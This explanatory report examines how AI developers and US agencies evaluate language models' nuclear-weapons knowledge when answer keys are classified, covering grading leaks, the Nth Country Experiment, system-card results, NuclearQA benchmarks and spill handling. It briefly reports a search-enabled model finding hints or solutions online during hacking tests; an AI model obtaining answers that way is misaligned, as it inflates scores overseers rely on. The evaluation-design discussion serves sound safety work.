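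Officials could avoid the problem by treating every answer to a question alike, right or wrong. They would then have to protect many wrong answers, and their authority to do so isn't obvious, because DOE may not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need. They could still justify it with the definition of classified matter, because if releasing only the wrong answers would reveal the right one, the released set would itself reveal classified information.

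### How much a verdict reveals

Verdicts can quickly reveal a secret. In a guessing game, for example, one person picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and a player guesses until she knows it.

If the replies are "too high" or "too low", she should always guess the middle of the remaining range. If she guesses 500 and the reply is "too low", she has ruled out half the numbers. Each further guess cuts the range by about half again, and because 1,000 halved ten times is less than one, ten verdicts are always enough. If the replies are only "right" or "wrong", each wrong guess rules out a single number, so she needs about 500 verdicts on average and 999 at worst.

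Bare right-or-wrong verdicts are much less safe if the player already knows something about the answer. If public sources or the model itself have narrowed the candidates to eight, she needs at most seven verdicts, because once seven candidates have failed, the eighth must be right. On average she needs between four and five. Evaluators often ask a model the same question many times to see how reliably it answers, so a single graded run could easily test all eight.

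Giving partial credit reveals more than marking the whole answer right or wrong. Suppose an answer contains three figures, each with ten possible values, which makes 1,000 combinations. If the grader only says whether the whole answer is right, finding the correct combination takes about 500 verdicts on average. If the grader marks each figure separately, it takes at most nine verdicts per figure, or 27 in all. Yet evaluators usually want detailed marks, because they show where a model is weak.

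Many real weapons questions call for an explanation instead of a number, and nobody without access to the answer key can be sure that the right answer is among the candidates. An uncleared evaluator therefore can't calculate how many verdicts would be safe to receive. Cryptography can hide the answer key while a program compares it with an answer, but anyone who sees the verdict still learns something about the key.

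### The Nth Country Experiment

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (then the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory) faced a similar grading problem in its Nth Country Experiment, which had young physicists design a nuclear explosive from unclassified sources. The "Nth country" was the unknown next country to get the bomb.

David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics, started working half-time on the Nth Country Experiment in May 1964. Robert Selden, an Army research associate who also had a new doctorate, joined them in March 1965. Frank, who helped run the project, reports in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967) that they spent about three person-years on it in total.

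Cleared weapons specialists working at the same site graded the designers' work. An informal committee of senior laboratory staff supervised the designers and later evaluated what they produced. The committee also stood in for the support staff a small country would have had, so the designers could request calculations and experimental results. Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote a critique of the design, using computer codes that the designers didn't have.

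The laboratory took great care not to give the designers hints. The designers could contact the committee only in writing and through one person, A. J. Hudgins, to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" (Dobson, Selden and Frank 1969, *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*). The committee and support staff never volunteered information and did only what the designers asked. Frank compared them to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether the road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is heading the wrong way.

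This slowed the designers down and reduced the feedback they got. In their part of Frank's report, they complained that they spent a great deal of time wording requests and interpreting replies. They also put off some questions and dropped others because they didn't want to look foolish in front of senior staff.

The designers still picked up hints, which they recorded. In one case, a secretary hurried around collecting notices for a seminar, apparently because they had gone out before anyone had declassified them. The designers concluded that the seminar's subject was important to the laboratory, although they had already been looking into it. They also noted that the remarks they recorded as possible leaks would have meant nothing from someone who knew no weapon design. The remarks were informative because the speakers had that knowledge, and for the same reason an engineer learns more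 from a cleared grader's "yes" than from an uncleared colleague's.

The designers submitted a complete draft of their final report in December 1966 and made their last corrections in March 1967, before they received a grade. The laboratory then tested the device on paper. On 10 April 1967 the committee held a small party for the designers, with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". Dobson and colleagues state that the laboratory gave them the test results that month. The laboratory still tried to keep them away from other classified information while they briefed government agencies, and Frank asked audiences not to reveal anything classified in their questions. The designers did not have an unrestricted discussion with laboratory staff until September 1968.

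Interviews from decades later, reported by the National Security Archive (2025), a research organization that publishes declassified documents, put the verdict at a different time. In this account, the designers learned whether their design would work only after their last briefing at Livermore, when Frank reportedly told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The reports from the 1960s are better evidence for the dates, but both accounts could be partly true if the designers received figures in 1967 and a plainer verdict later.

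The public has learned much less about the grade. According to Dobson and colleagues, officials treated the fact that the experiment had succeeded as unclassified, but almost any further detail was Secret Restricted Data. The National Security Archive notes that DOE removed the conclusions about whether the design was practicable when it released the reports. Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, therefore argued in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that outsiders couldn't tell whether the design was any good. He wrote before the 1969 report came out in 2025, so he hadn't seen its statement that the experiment succeeded. But that statement doesn't give the standard the laboratory used, so outsiders still can't check the grade.

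The experiment shows that a laboratory can grade answers to a secret question if it has cleared graders and strictly controls what they say. It is a less useful model for telling people the results, because Livermore's designers had Q clearances and the laboratory could lawfully tell them how they had done, whereas most engineers at an AI company have no such clearance. The laboratory also had to grade only one design in three years.

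### Checking answers with physics

Uncleared evaluators can check some answers themselves, because physics and arithmetic are public. For example, they can reject a claim that a 2-kilowatt kettle boils a litre of water in ten seconds, because heating the water from 20°C takes about 335 kilojoules and the kettle supplies only 20 in that time. They can likewise reject a weapons answer if its figures contradict one another or violate a known physical law, and they can often confirm an answer that depends only on published data.

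Checking whether an answer is consistent with known physics is much better at exposing a wrong answer than at confirming a right one. For example, a kettle might boil a litre of water in three minutes or in four, depending on how much heat it loses, and someone has to time it to find out which. The Argonne physicists who reviewed Howard Morland's article for *The Progressive* had the same difficulty confirming whether his diagrams were correct.

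A simulation can do more, since it produces a figure to compare with the model's. The Nth Country designers based their predictions on calculations and thought their design was credible without a test. But in Frank's report, Eby and Germain write that the laboratory's own codes disagreed with two of the designers' numbers. Eby and Germain also thought confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. The designers, three able newcomers, got far enough with open physics for the laboratory to call the experiment a success, but open physics didn't reveal which of their figures were off.

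Wellerstein explains why such confidence is hard to get from calculation alone. American and Soviet designers calibrated their equations with the results of thousands of test explosions. He wrote that even in 2012 it was not really possible to simulate a specific weapon from first principles. Computers have become much faster since then, and AI models can now write much of the code, so the calculation is probably less of an obstacle. But an uncleared team still can't check its simulation against classified test data.

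If a team built a simulation good enough to confirm a secret figure, the result would, on a plain reading of the Atomic Energy Act, be Restricted Data as soon as the computer produced it. The team would then have to protect both the result and the answer it had graded as classified records.

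## What tests built from unclassified questions can show

Most AI developers that test nuclear knowledge ask only questions with unclassified answers. The main exception is Anthropic, which has an arrangement with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. With unclassified questions, an evaluator can write an answer key, train graders and publish the score without a clearance. These questions can give good evidence about the subjects they cover, but an evaluator needs a separate argument to extend the result to classified subjects.

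### OpenAI's nuclear questions

OpenAI described its nuclear tests in two system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model to report its risks. The *o1 system card* (2024) covers o1, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers, and the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI gave both systems the same two sets of multiple-choice questions, written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

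The larger set has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on subjects relevant to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The subjects include radiation detection, reactor physics, the theft of nuclear material and the physics of weapons. On this set o1 beat GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by 20%, and deep research beat o1 by 3%. The smaller set has 87 harder questions, which require calculation, connections between fields and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts rarely write down. OpenAI describes the information in them as unclassified but potentially sensitive. On these questions o1 scored 70% and deep research 74%.

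The gap between 70% and 74% is only three or four questions. Guessing also inflates multiple-choice scores. If each question had four options, o1 could answer 60% of them reliably, pick at random on the rest, and score 70% on average.

Most of the 87 questions may have little to do with nuclear explosives. OpenAI lists ten topics (it counts nine), including sabotage of power plants, devices that spread radioactive material, and illicit acquisition of medical isotopes. Only two, enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices, are directly about making a nuclear explosive. If Hecla spread his questions evenly, those two topics would account for about 17 questions, and each answer would change the score on them by about six percentage points. A score for the whole set can't show whether the models did better or worse on those two topics.

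Deep research raised another problem because it can search the web and may find the answer key. In OpenAI's hacking tests, deep research with web access succeeded in 56.8% of its attempts at college-level challenges, but the rate was 39% once OpenAI left out attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online. Hecla's questions are not online, so deep research could not have copied his answers, but outsiders also can't check his key for mistakes.

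For o1, OpenAI also recruited nine experts on radiological and nuclear weapons and screened them for industry and government experience. After learning the company's risk levels and taking a 20-question quiz on them, the experts held 42 conversations with a version of the model without safety training and rated each on whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Other experts reviewed the four conversations initially rated High and lowered each to Low or Medium, which left 32 at Low and 10 at Medium.

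Conversations cover more material than multiple-choice questions, but they are harder to grade. The danger of an answer about weapon design depends partly on whether it is right, and OpenAI used no classified information that could settle this. The reviewers may have corrected four overreactions by the first experts, or they may have missed something those experts noticed. OpenAI rated o1 Low overall after finding that the released version refused every Medium and High prompt. The refusals are evidence that the safety training worked on those prompts, but the model could still have had the knowledge to answer them.

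In both system cards, OpenAI said that it had not used or accessed classified information or Restricted Data, and that this limited its ability to assess some steps of weapons development. It said a comprehensive evaluation would require working with DOE. It concluded from the unclassified evidence that neither model could "meaningfully assist" in developing nuclear or radiological weapons.

The scores alone don't support that conclusion, because OpenAI reported no human score on the nuclear questions. It did report human scores for some of its biology tests. On one set of tacit-knowledge questions, OpenAI found that deep research scored up to 72%, compared with 80% for a consensus of experts. Without a comparison like this, nobody can tell whether 74% on the nuclear questions is what a good student would score or what a leading specialist would.

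### How developers treat nuclear knowledge now

When OpenAI tested o1 and deep research, nuclear weapons belonged to one of the risk categories that determined whether it could release a model. In April 2025, a new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research categories, where OpenAI studies the threat and tries to develop better tests. Under this version, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the use of AI to improve AI, and requires safeguards when a model crosses a threshold for one of these risks.

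OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the company can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. Nuclear weapons probably failed this criterion, given what OpenAI had written about needing DOE. A company that watches nuclear knowledge less closely when it can't measure it well may be slow to notice an improvement. If a model does reach a dangerous level, OpenAI plans to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government, "accounting for the complexity of classified information handling".

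On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published another policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with new Californian and European rules. The company wrote that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". It promised to keep researching the threat and to consult national security officials about how to assess it.

In the same policy, OpenAI wrote that it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. This precaution could matter a great deal for nuclear weapons, because an uncleared team can rule out very little about them. But OpenAI defined the upper two of its three danger tiers in terms of biological and chemical threats, so the precaution has no nuclear threshold to apply to.

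In biology, OpenAI can get new answer keys from laboratories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) adds three tests based on unpublished experimental results. In one, the model sees measurements for about half of 411 mutations of a human protein and has to predict the rest. OpenAI then compares the predictions with the laboratory's measurements. The closest nuclear equivalent would use data from weapons tests, but an uncleared evaluator can't obtain the classified part of those data.

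xAI, the developer of the Grok models, decided not to test at all. In xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025), the company wrote that it does not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, and cited the strength of existing controls on the spread of weapons. Yet xAI also found that the model far exceeded human experts on its biology tests. A model that strong in one science could be strong in nuclear science too, and xAI had no test that would reveal it.

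### NuclearQA and NuclearQAv2

Two DOE laboratories have built unclassified tests. The first was NuclearQA, a 100-question test from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Acharya and colleagues found that software for extracting questions from text produced poor ones, so they had specialists write every question by hand. The questions are split about evenly between easy, medium and hard, and three quarters need only a short answer. One question is how many neutrons an atom of uranium-238 has. NNSA's nonproliferation research office supported the work, and the laboratory cleared the paper for public release.

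The expert who marked the answers was the only safeguard against bad grading and the main expense. Acharya and colleagues wrote that a test with thousands of questions would need some automation. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026), developed at Los Alamos National Laboratory, used some automation. Its 1,239 questions are based on a single nuclear engineering textbook. Of these, 750 are true-or-false or yes-or-no questions, 206 need a number and 283 need a short phrase. Experts wrote some of the true-or-false questions, and the numerical ones came from the textbook's exercises. An older language model, Llama 3 70B, generated the rest, and the researchers removed unclear ones by hand.

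NuclearQAv2 grades answers automatically, without an expert. A program checks true-or-false answers for an exact match and accepts any number within 15% of the reference answer. A second language model judges whether a phrase means the same as the one in the key.

The 15% margin allows for rounding, but it can also accept wrong answers. It would accept 7 instead of 8 as the atomic number of oxygen, a worse error than the 7.99 that discouraged Acharya and colleagues from using automatic marking. Such simple questions may be rare among textbook exercises, which usually ask for a calculated quantity.

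Yuchi and colleagues tested nine models three times each. These are the average percentages of correct answers for the best four and two weaker ones:

| Model | True or false | Number | Short phrase | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 79.9 | 72.3 | 81.0 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 80.2 | 66.5 | 82.3 | 78.4 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B (NVIDIA) | 79.2 | 74.1 | 79.3 | 78.4 |
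| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 76.0 | 57.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 38.3 | 3.1 | 51.6 | 35.5 |

Some of these results probably reflect the test as much as the models. Mistral 7B did worse than chance on true-or-false questions, perhaps because it often failed to answer in the format the program required. The four best models all scored within about a point of one another on the same questions, which might mean that part of the answer key is wrong or ambiguous. One sample question asks how much natural uranium a batch of reactor fuel requires, but doesn't state how much of the useful isotope the enrichment plant leaves behind, which affects the answer. When the questions are unclassified, anyone who has the key can find and fix such faults.

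The scores may also understate what the models can do. Yuchi and colleagues told the models to answer without explanation, which can hurt performance on calculations with several steps. Better prompting, tools or training might raise the numerical scores in particular. OpenAI has also since released stronger models.

Even a perfect score on NuclearQAv2 would only show knowledge of civil nuclear engineering. The textbook covers reactors and the physics behind them, which DOE presumes are unclassified, unlike the detailed design of a nuclear explosive. Many reactor engineers could do well on the test without knowing how to design a weapon. But the subjects overlap, and the designers in the Nth Country Experiment made substantial progress on a weapon design with general training and public sources. A model that fails the test is therefore unlikely to work out much about weapons by itself, but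 a model that passes might or might not be able to.

OpenAI similarly says that some of its own tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but can't establish that a model has it. Such a test can help rule out a capability only while models do badly on it. Several models now score close to 80% on NuclearQAv2, so a developer can no longer use it to argue that those models lack the basic knowledge.

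### How far a partial score reaches

Suppose an evaluator lists every question that belongs on a full test of weapons knowledge. She can grade 60% of them without classified information, and the model gets 80% of those right, which is 48% of the full list. The model's overall accuracy is therefore between 48%, if it gets all the remaining questions wrong, and 88%, if it gets them all right.

More generally, let *g* be the share of the questions that she can grade, *s* the model's score on them and *u* its unknown score on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

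*A* = *gs* + (1 − *g*)*u*.

Since *u* can be anything from 0 to 1, *A* can be anything from *gs* to *gs* + (1 − *g*). With the same score of 80%, the range depends heavily on how much of the list is open:

| Share of questions graded (*g*) | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 82% |
| 60% | 48% | 88% |
| 30% | 24% | 94% |

The width of the range always equals the share she can't grade. More questions on the same open subjects, or better graders, would make the 80% more reliable but would not narrow the range. If that score came from 100 questions, sampling error would widen the range to about 43% to 93%.

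The missing questions can also change the ranking of two models. If a second model scores 60% on the open questions, its overall accuracy lies between 36% and 76%, which overlaps with the range for the first. The second model would be more accurate overall if it led by more than 30 percentage points on the secret questions. This could happen if the first model's developer had removed weapons material from the training data, or if the second model had learned from leaked documents.

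An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming, for example, that the model does no better on secret questions than on open ones, because its training data contains less about the secret ones. The range then becomes 48% to 80%. The assumption is reasonable, but she can't test it without the secret answers.

She may not know the 60% either. Someone without access to Restricted Data can't list every question that matters, because some concern things she has never heard of. Cleared experts could estimate the share for her, but their list of missing subjects might be sensitive. Even unclassified questions can become classified when collected together.

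### When the secret questions are the hardest steps

An average score counts every question equally, but someone who wants to build something has to get all the essential steps right. Suppose that repairing a certain watch takes ten steps, six in a public manual and four known only to the manufacturer. If a model gets each public step right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all six right about 26% of the time. Its chance of giving a complete set of correct instructions then ranges from zero, if it always fails the manufacturer's steps, to about 26%, if it always gets them right.

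The better a model scores on the public steps, the less informative the test is about the whole job. A model that gets each of the six public steps right only half the time has less than a 2% chance of describing the entire repair correctly, however well it does on the remaining steps. If it gets all six right every time, that chance could be anything from zero to 100%.

The low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a person with the manual can correct the model's mistakes on the public steps and needs the model least for those steps. Safety evaluators often care about uplift, which is how much a model improves on what a person or group could achieve without it. In the watch example, most of the uplift would come from the four steps that aren't in the manual, which an open test leaves out.

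A model can still provide some uplift from open knowledge. It may save its user months of searching and explain sources that the user would otherwise misread. Judge Warren stressed in the *Progressive* case that picking out the relevant facts takes skill, and a model might also supply some of it. OpenAI's 87 questions test part of that skill, since they require making connections between fields.

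The classified questions probably cover many of the hardest steps in designing a weapon, since DOE keeps information secret partly because it would help someone build one. But secrecy and difficulty don't always match. Some classified facts wouldn't help a beginner much, and some of the hardest tasks, such as obtaining the nuclear material, are hard mainly for practical reasons.

### The argument from fissile material

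OpenAI relies on the practical difficulties of building a nuclear weapon when it assesses the risk. A weapon needs fissile material, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The company wrote that this material and the facilities for producing it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to conceal. Its 2026 framework again cited these barriers, along with the need for specialized equipment.

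A small group's chance of building a nuclear weapon is limited by its chance of obtaining enough fissile material. If that chance were one in a thousand, even perfect design advice could not raise the group's chance of building a weapon above one in a thousand. A developer could reasonably conclude, without knowing whether its model's answers are right, that the model adds little to the danger from such a group.

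The argument therefore provides no evidence about what the model knows. The limit would be one in a thousand whether the model knew nothing about weapon design or everything. A developer who relied on this argument alone could not tell that a new model knew far more than the last one.

The argument is weaker for governments. A country with its own enrichment plants may already be able to produce fissile material, so gaps in its design knowledge could delay it more. Judge Warren worried about such countries in the *Progressive* case.

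A model could also weaken the physical barriers to getting nuclear material if it gave useful help with theft and diversion, enrichment technology or ways of evading detectors. Developers who rely on those barriers therefore have a particular reason to test these subjects. OpenAI's unclassified questions cover all three, so some of this testing can be done without classified information.

A device that only spreads radioactive material doesn't need fissile material. It can use medical or industrial radioactive sources, and OpenAI included the illicit acquisition of both among its topics. For these devices, an AI developer can't rely on the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium, and has to consider how well the other sources are protected.

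## Handling questions, answer keys and transcripts that may be classified

A test built entirely from unclassified questions can still produce classified records, because the team doesn't control what the model writes. The team's questions, answer keys and marks can be sensitive too. The table below shows how, using a bakery's bread recipe as a harmless example of a secret.

| Test artifact | How it could become sensitive | Example, if a bread recipe were secret |
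|---|---|---|
| Question | It may presuppose a secret fact | "Why does the malt go in before the salt?" |
| Answer key | It contains the answer, which an uncleared author may get right without knowing it | "Malt, 2% of the weight of the flour" |
| Scoring guide | Its margins and required points outline the answer | "Must mention malt; accept 1.5% to 2.5%" |
| Output | It may contain a correct secret among errors | A recipe with the right amount of malt and the wrong oven temperature |
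| Written reasoning | It may contain a secret that is missing from the final answer | The model works out the amount of malt, then declines to give it |
| Automated grader's verdict | It may repeat or correct the answer | "Wrong: the malt should be 2%" |
| Log | It may hold copies of everything above, plus searches and calculations | Every draft of the recipe and every page the model consulted |
| Score table | Next to the answers, the marks identify the right ones | Full marks for answer 7 |
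| Error analysis | Explaining a mistake often means giving the right answer | "The model used sugar where the recipe has malt" |

How much a question reveals depends on who wrote it. Someone without a clearance who asks why material A is added before material B may only be guessing that the process uses A, but if a cleared author asks, anyone who reads the question learns that it does. A cleared author can avoid this by asking which materials are used and in what order, but the answers will then vary more and be harder to grade. Multiple-choice questions are riskier because one of the options has to be right. Anyone who sees a cleared author's four options has narrowed the answer to four possibilities, even without the key.

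Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a developer may store this text without showing it to users. A team that sorts transcripts by their final answers could file a refusal as harmless and overlook Restricted Data in the reasoning above it.

An error analysis can be valuable to an adversary who has made the same mistake. Quist describes how, before the United States entered the Second World War, American scientists withheld a measurement indicating that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and ignored graphite for the rest of the war. A note explaining their error might have changed the German programme.

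### Compilation

Unclassified records can become classified when combined. Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations describes two ways this can happen. In classification by association, two or more unclassified facts combine in a specific way to make a classified statement. In classification by compilation, a large number of often similar items gain enough value from their "selection, arrangement, or completeness" to merit classification as a whole.

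In the bakery, one employee might mention that the bread has an unusual ingredient, and a neighbour might notice that a malt supplier delivers every Tuesday. Together, the two facts reveal by association that the ingredient is malt. Compilation is more like collecting the bakery's invoices. A rival learns almost nothing from a single flour invoice. But if he picks out a complete set of invoices for bread ingredients and arranges them by month beside the number of loaves sold, he can work out the proportions.

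An RD Derivative Classifier can classify a compilation only if a topic in a classification guide applies to it. Otherwise, the director of DOE's Office of Classification decides. Officials never mark individual parts of a compilation as classified or unclassified, so its holder can't tell which items to remove to make the rest safe.

A set of test questions can be classified even if no single question is, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time can miss the problem. For example, a list of 200 questions from cleared experts might show which problems the experts consider important, even if each question could appear in a textbook.

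A ranked set of a model's best answers is more dangerous than the raw outputs. Suppose a model gives ten conflicting answers to each of five questions. A reader could combine them in 100,000 ways, most of them wrong. If someone who can recognize the right answers lists the best one for each question, only one combination is left. The list contains no new text, but it spares the reader most of the work of finding the right answers. An uncleared team's ranking is less reliable, though it could still help if the team judges better than chance.

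### Why an automated grader adds to the problem

Using a language model as the grader reduces the number of people who read the outputs but creates more records. The grading program usually inserts the relevant part of the answer key into every request, so if it grades 30 answers to a question, its log may contain 30 copies of that part.

An AI grader without an answer key works out its own reference answer, and the better it is at physics, the more likely that answer is to be Restricted Data. The grader's verdict is then another document to protect. If another company hosts the grader, each request also sends the answer being graded to that company's servers.

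The team could tell the grader to return only a mark, without an explanation. But the requests would still contain the answers and any key, and the grader's mistakes would be harder to catch.

### How many documents a test can produce

Suppose a team tests three versions of a model on 200 questions and samples ten answers to each question from each version. It will have 200 × 10 × 3 = 6,000 transcripts. If 0.5% of them need a classification review, that is 30 documents.

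Each of the 30 items may exist in many places. If the run log, the grader's records and an analyst's working file each hold a copy, the team has 90 copies to find. If the company also makes a full backup every night and keeps each one for 30 days, the backups will eventually hold another 2,700 copies.

The 30 documents could all come from one question, since ten samples from each of three versions make 30 transcripts. The team could then drop that question with little loss to the test. But if each transcript independently had a 0.5% chance of needing review, the 30 would come from about 28 different questions. Dropping them would remove 14% of the test, probably including many of the questions closest to weapon design.

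The number of transcripts to review could also be far higher than 30. UCOR, a DOE contractor that cleans up former nuclear sites in Tennessee, describes its practice in *All materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed*. Its staff must send every new document in a "classified subject area", meaning any subject for which classification guidance exists, for review, even if the information in it is unclassified. If all 200 questions fell in such an area, a team following this practice would have to submit all 6,000 transcripts. At 15 minutes each, a classifier would need 1,500 hours, or nearly nine months of full-time work, compared with seven and a half hours for 30.

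### What to do with a suspect output

DOE wrote most of its procedures for its own staff and contractors, so an uncleared AI team has to adapt them. But the classification provisions of Part 1045 cover any person, including a corporation, that generates material that potentially contains Restricted Data.

The team should first stop the run and stop reading. Asking the model to confirm or expand on the answer may create more classified text. Pasting the answer into a search engine or another model to check it sends a copy to another company.

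Under Part 1045, the team must protect the document at the highest level and category it might contain until someone with authority has reviewed it. The team must also mark it as a working paper, with the date and the words "Draft" or "Working Paper" on the front, and the highest potential classification at the top and bottom of each page. The team needs no special authority to apply these markings. A classifier must review a working paper that contains Restricted Data before it leaves the group that produced it, before it is filed permanently, or once more than 180 days have passed since its last change.

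An uncleared company can follow the marking rules but not the protection rules, because it has no cleared staff or approved storage. It can still limit the damage by having one person take charge of the document, remove it from shared folders, pause any program that copies it, and list everyone who has opened it. The Department of Energy will probably want that list. When classified information gets out, the department's headquarters staff try to establish how many people received it and their citizenship, according to *Incidents of Security Concern* (2023).

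Headquarters staff report a suspected incident to their own security officer, but an AI company with no government contract has no such officer. It can write to the director of the Office of Classification, whose postal address is in Part 1045. Anyone may send the director questions about classification policies and procedures, and the director tries to reply within 60 days. A company that already works with NNSA can presumably get an answer sooner. Zhang and Henderson think that informal contacts might serve a few large developers but that smaller ones need a clear process.

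The first message should ask only how to deliver a document for review, without quoting or describing the suspect answer. A message such as "the third answer to question 12 looks right" could be unsafe if the recipient already had the transcripts. Department of Energy (DOE) headquarters staff may give only unclassified information when they report an incident on an ordinary telephone. DOE also warns them that details of an incident may be classified, and tells them to consult a classifier before they put anything in writing.

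The company shouldn't e-mail the document either, because DOE headquarters treats a classified e-mail on an unapproved network as an incident even if it is encrypted. Classified mail probably isn't an option, because DOE exchanges it through approved addresses, and an uncleared company is unlikely to have one. The company would probably have to ask DOE to collect the document or name a cleared site that could receive it. Part 1045 requires people with access to Restricted Data to use secure means when they propose declassifying something, but it specifies no secure method for an uncleared company to submit a transcript for review.

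The company may then wait for months. If no classification guide covers the text, the holder must protect it as at least Secret Restricted Data until the director decides. Reviews by the Department of Energy's intelligence office are also slow. Its *DOE-IN Prepublication Review Process* advises authors to allow up to 30 days, or 90 for longer material. The office accepts only full and final texts. If a classification office had the same rule, a team couldn't submit results while a test was still running.

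If the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy decides that privately produced information is Restricted Data, DOE must announce the decision in the *Federal Register*. The notice doesn't have to reveal any details, but if it appeared soon after a company submitted a single transcript, people who knew about the submission could guess which text it concerned.

### Equipment and backups after a spill

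If the transcript contains Restricted Data, the company has had a spill, meaning classified information is on a system or with a person not authorized to hold it. At DOE headquarters, an inquiry officer's priority is to contain the incident, for example by securing documents and having staff remove the data from e-mail servers so that nobody can recover it. The officer then looks for the cause and judges how likely it is that an unauthorized person saw the information.

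Under the headquarters guidelines for e-mail, officials consider a compromise unlikely if the message stayed inside the firewall and staff sanitized the system within 8 hours, or within 24 hours if the sender had encrypted the message. They treat a compromise as confirmed if any addressee lacked authorization. By that standard, an uncleared evaluator who reads a secret in a transcript has already caused a confirmed compromise, even if someone quickly deletes the file.

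The headquarters procedure has no specific rule for backups. But the Department of Energy's newer order on security incidents, *Safeguards and Security Program Management Operations* (2024), also counts information as compromised if it has left proper control and nobody can bring it back. An old backup at a commercial storage company might meet that definition if the company can't find or erase every copy. The AI company may have to wipe or destroy drives that also hold unrelated work, so keeping weapons tests on separate drives from the start is cheaper.

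An AI company should ask DOE before it deletes a suspect document. If it erases every copy, nobody can review the text, and the company may never learn whether it had a spill. Deletion might also look like concealment. Zhang and Henderson write that the Secretary of Energy can subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs. But while the company keeps the document, it may be storing Restricted Data unlawfully. Part 1045 doesn't resolve this conflict for a company without approved storage.

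It is also unclear whether a private company has to report a spill at all. The 2024 order applies to cleared offices at the Department of Energy (DOE) and to contractors whose contracts include its requirements. *DOE O 471.6 Chg 4 (LtdChg), Information Security*, the department's order on protecting classified information, is also directed at DOE offices and contractors. DOE's enforcement policy offers contractors incentives to report their own violations promptly, but a company without a contract can't count on the same treatment.

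Part 1045 appears to require such a company to have the document reviewed. For most violations, though, the only sanctions it mentions are administrative, such as a reprimand or suspension, which have little effect on someone without a government job or contract. The offences in the Atomic Energy Act still apply to everyone.

The Department of Energy (DOE) might judge an AI company much as it judges its own workers. In one example from the 2024 order, an employee copies public text into a document on an unclassified system without realizing that the text is classified. DOE considers the copying inadvertent, but distributing the document can be negligent. If someone has specifically warned the employee that the material is probably classified, failing to get a review is gross negligence. An AI team's first suspect output might likewise count as a warning about the rest of the run.

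### Choices before the test

A team can reduce these problems before it asks the first question, but each precaution costs some evidence about the model.

The simplest choice is to avoid the subject. The team then has no suspect answers to those questions, but it can't tell whether a new model knows more about the subject than the last one, and it may still get an answer about weapons when it asks about reactors. Leaving out a subject can also attract attention. Quist reports that a Russian expert noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus appeared in American journals in 1940 and 1941, and concluded that the United States had classified the field. Readers might draw a similar conclusion if a developer published results on every nuclear subject except one.

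Keeping records for less time reduces the number of copies. In the example with 30 suspect documents, keeping one nightly backup instead of 30 would cut the backup copies from 2,700 to 90. The team could also delete each transcript after scoring it, but then it couldn't re-mark the answers if it later found a mistake in the answer key, and an outside auditor couldn't check the scores. Deleting a record also doesn't undo the disclosure to anyone who has already read it. The team should set the deletion schedule before the test and suspend deletion when an answer looks suspect.

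The team can prevent many accidental copies by running the model on a computer with no internet connection, excluding that computer from the company's ordinary backups and letting only a few people read the results. But a model without web search or its usual tools may do worse than it would for a real user, so the test could understate the danger. An outside evaluator can't isolate a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Even an isolated computer needs government approval to hold Restricted Data.

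Arranging a reviewer in advance preserves the most evidence. The committee that reviewed fission papers in 1940 is a precedent. Quist writes that it sent sensitive papers to only a few researchers, and that journals would eventually publish them with their original dates so that the authors kept credit for their discoveries. An AI company could similarly date its results and withhold them until a review is complete. But the government would have to supply or authorize the reviewer, and the company might have to release a new model before the review ended.

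The reviewer should see the questions before the test begins. At 15 minutes each, 200 questions would take 50 hours, a thirtieth of the time needed to review all 6,000 transcripts. The reviewer could also check the set for compilation and remove questions that presuppose a secret. But the reviewer cannot predict everything the model will write, so the team would still need an agreed way to deliver suspect answers. If a company can arrange only one precaution, reviewing the questions beforehand is probably the best choice, because it keeps the questions in the test and gives the team someone to call.

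## Grading inside a classified setting

A company that can't lawfully hold a secret answer key can provide its model to people who can. In 2024 Anthropic let specialists from NNSA test its Claude models on a Top Secret system, where cleared graders can discuss the model's mistakes openly among themselves. This removes the main obstacle to grading, but makes it harder to get the best performance out of the model and to finish testing before the developer releases the next one.

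### The steps

Public accounts leave out most of NNSA's procedure, but the secrecy rules and the practical needs of testing largely determine the steps.

The developer and the agency must first agree on which versions of the model to test, when to test them, who may copy the weights and what the developer may learn afterwards. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that NNSA needed to keep information classified, while the company needed to protect its users' data.

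They also have to decide which danger to measure. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes two. A model might significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon, or it might substantially help a state programme with moderate resources, for example with a new design. The two dangers call for different questions because a novice may need help with steps that a state's engineers mastered long ago.

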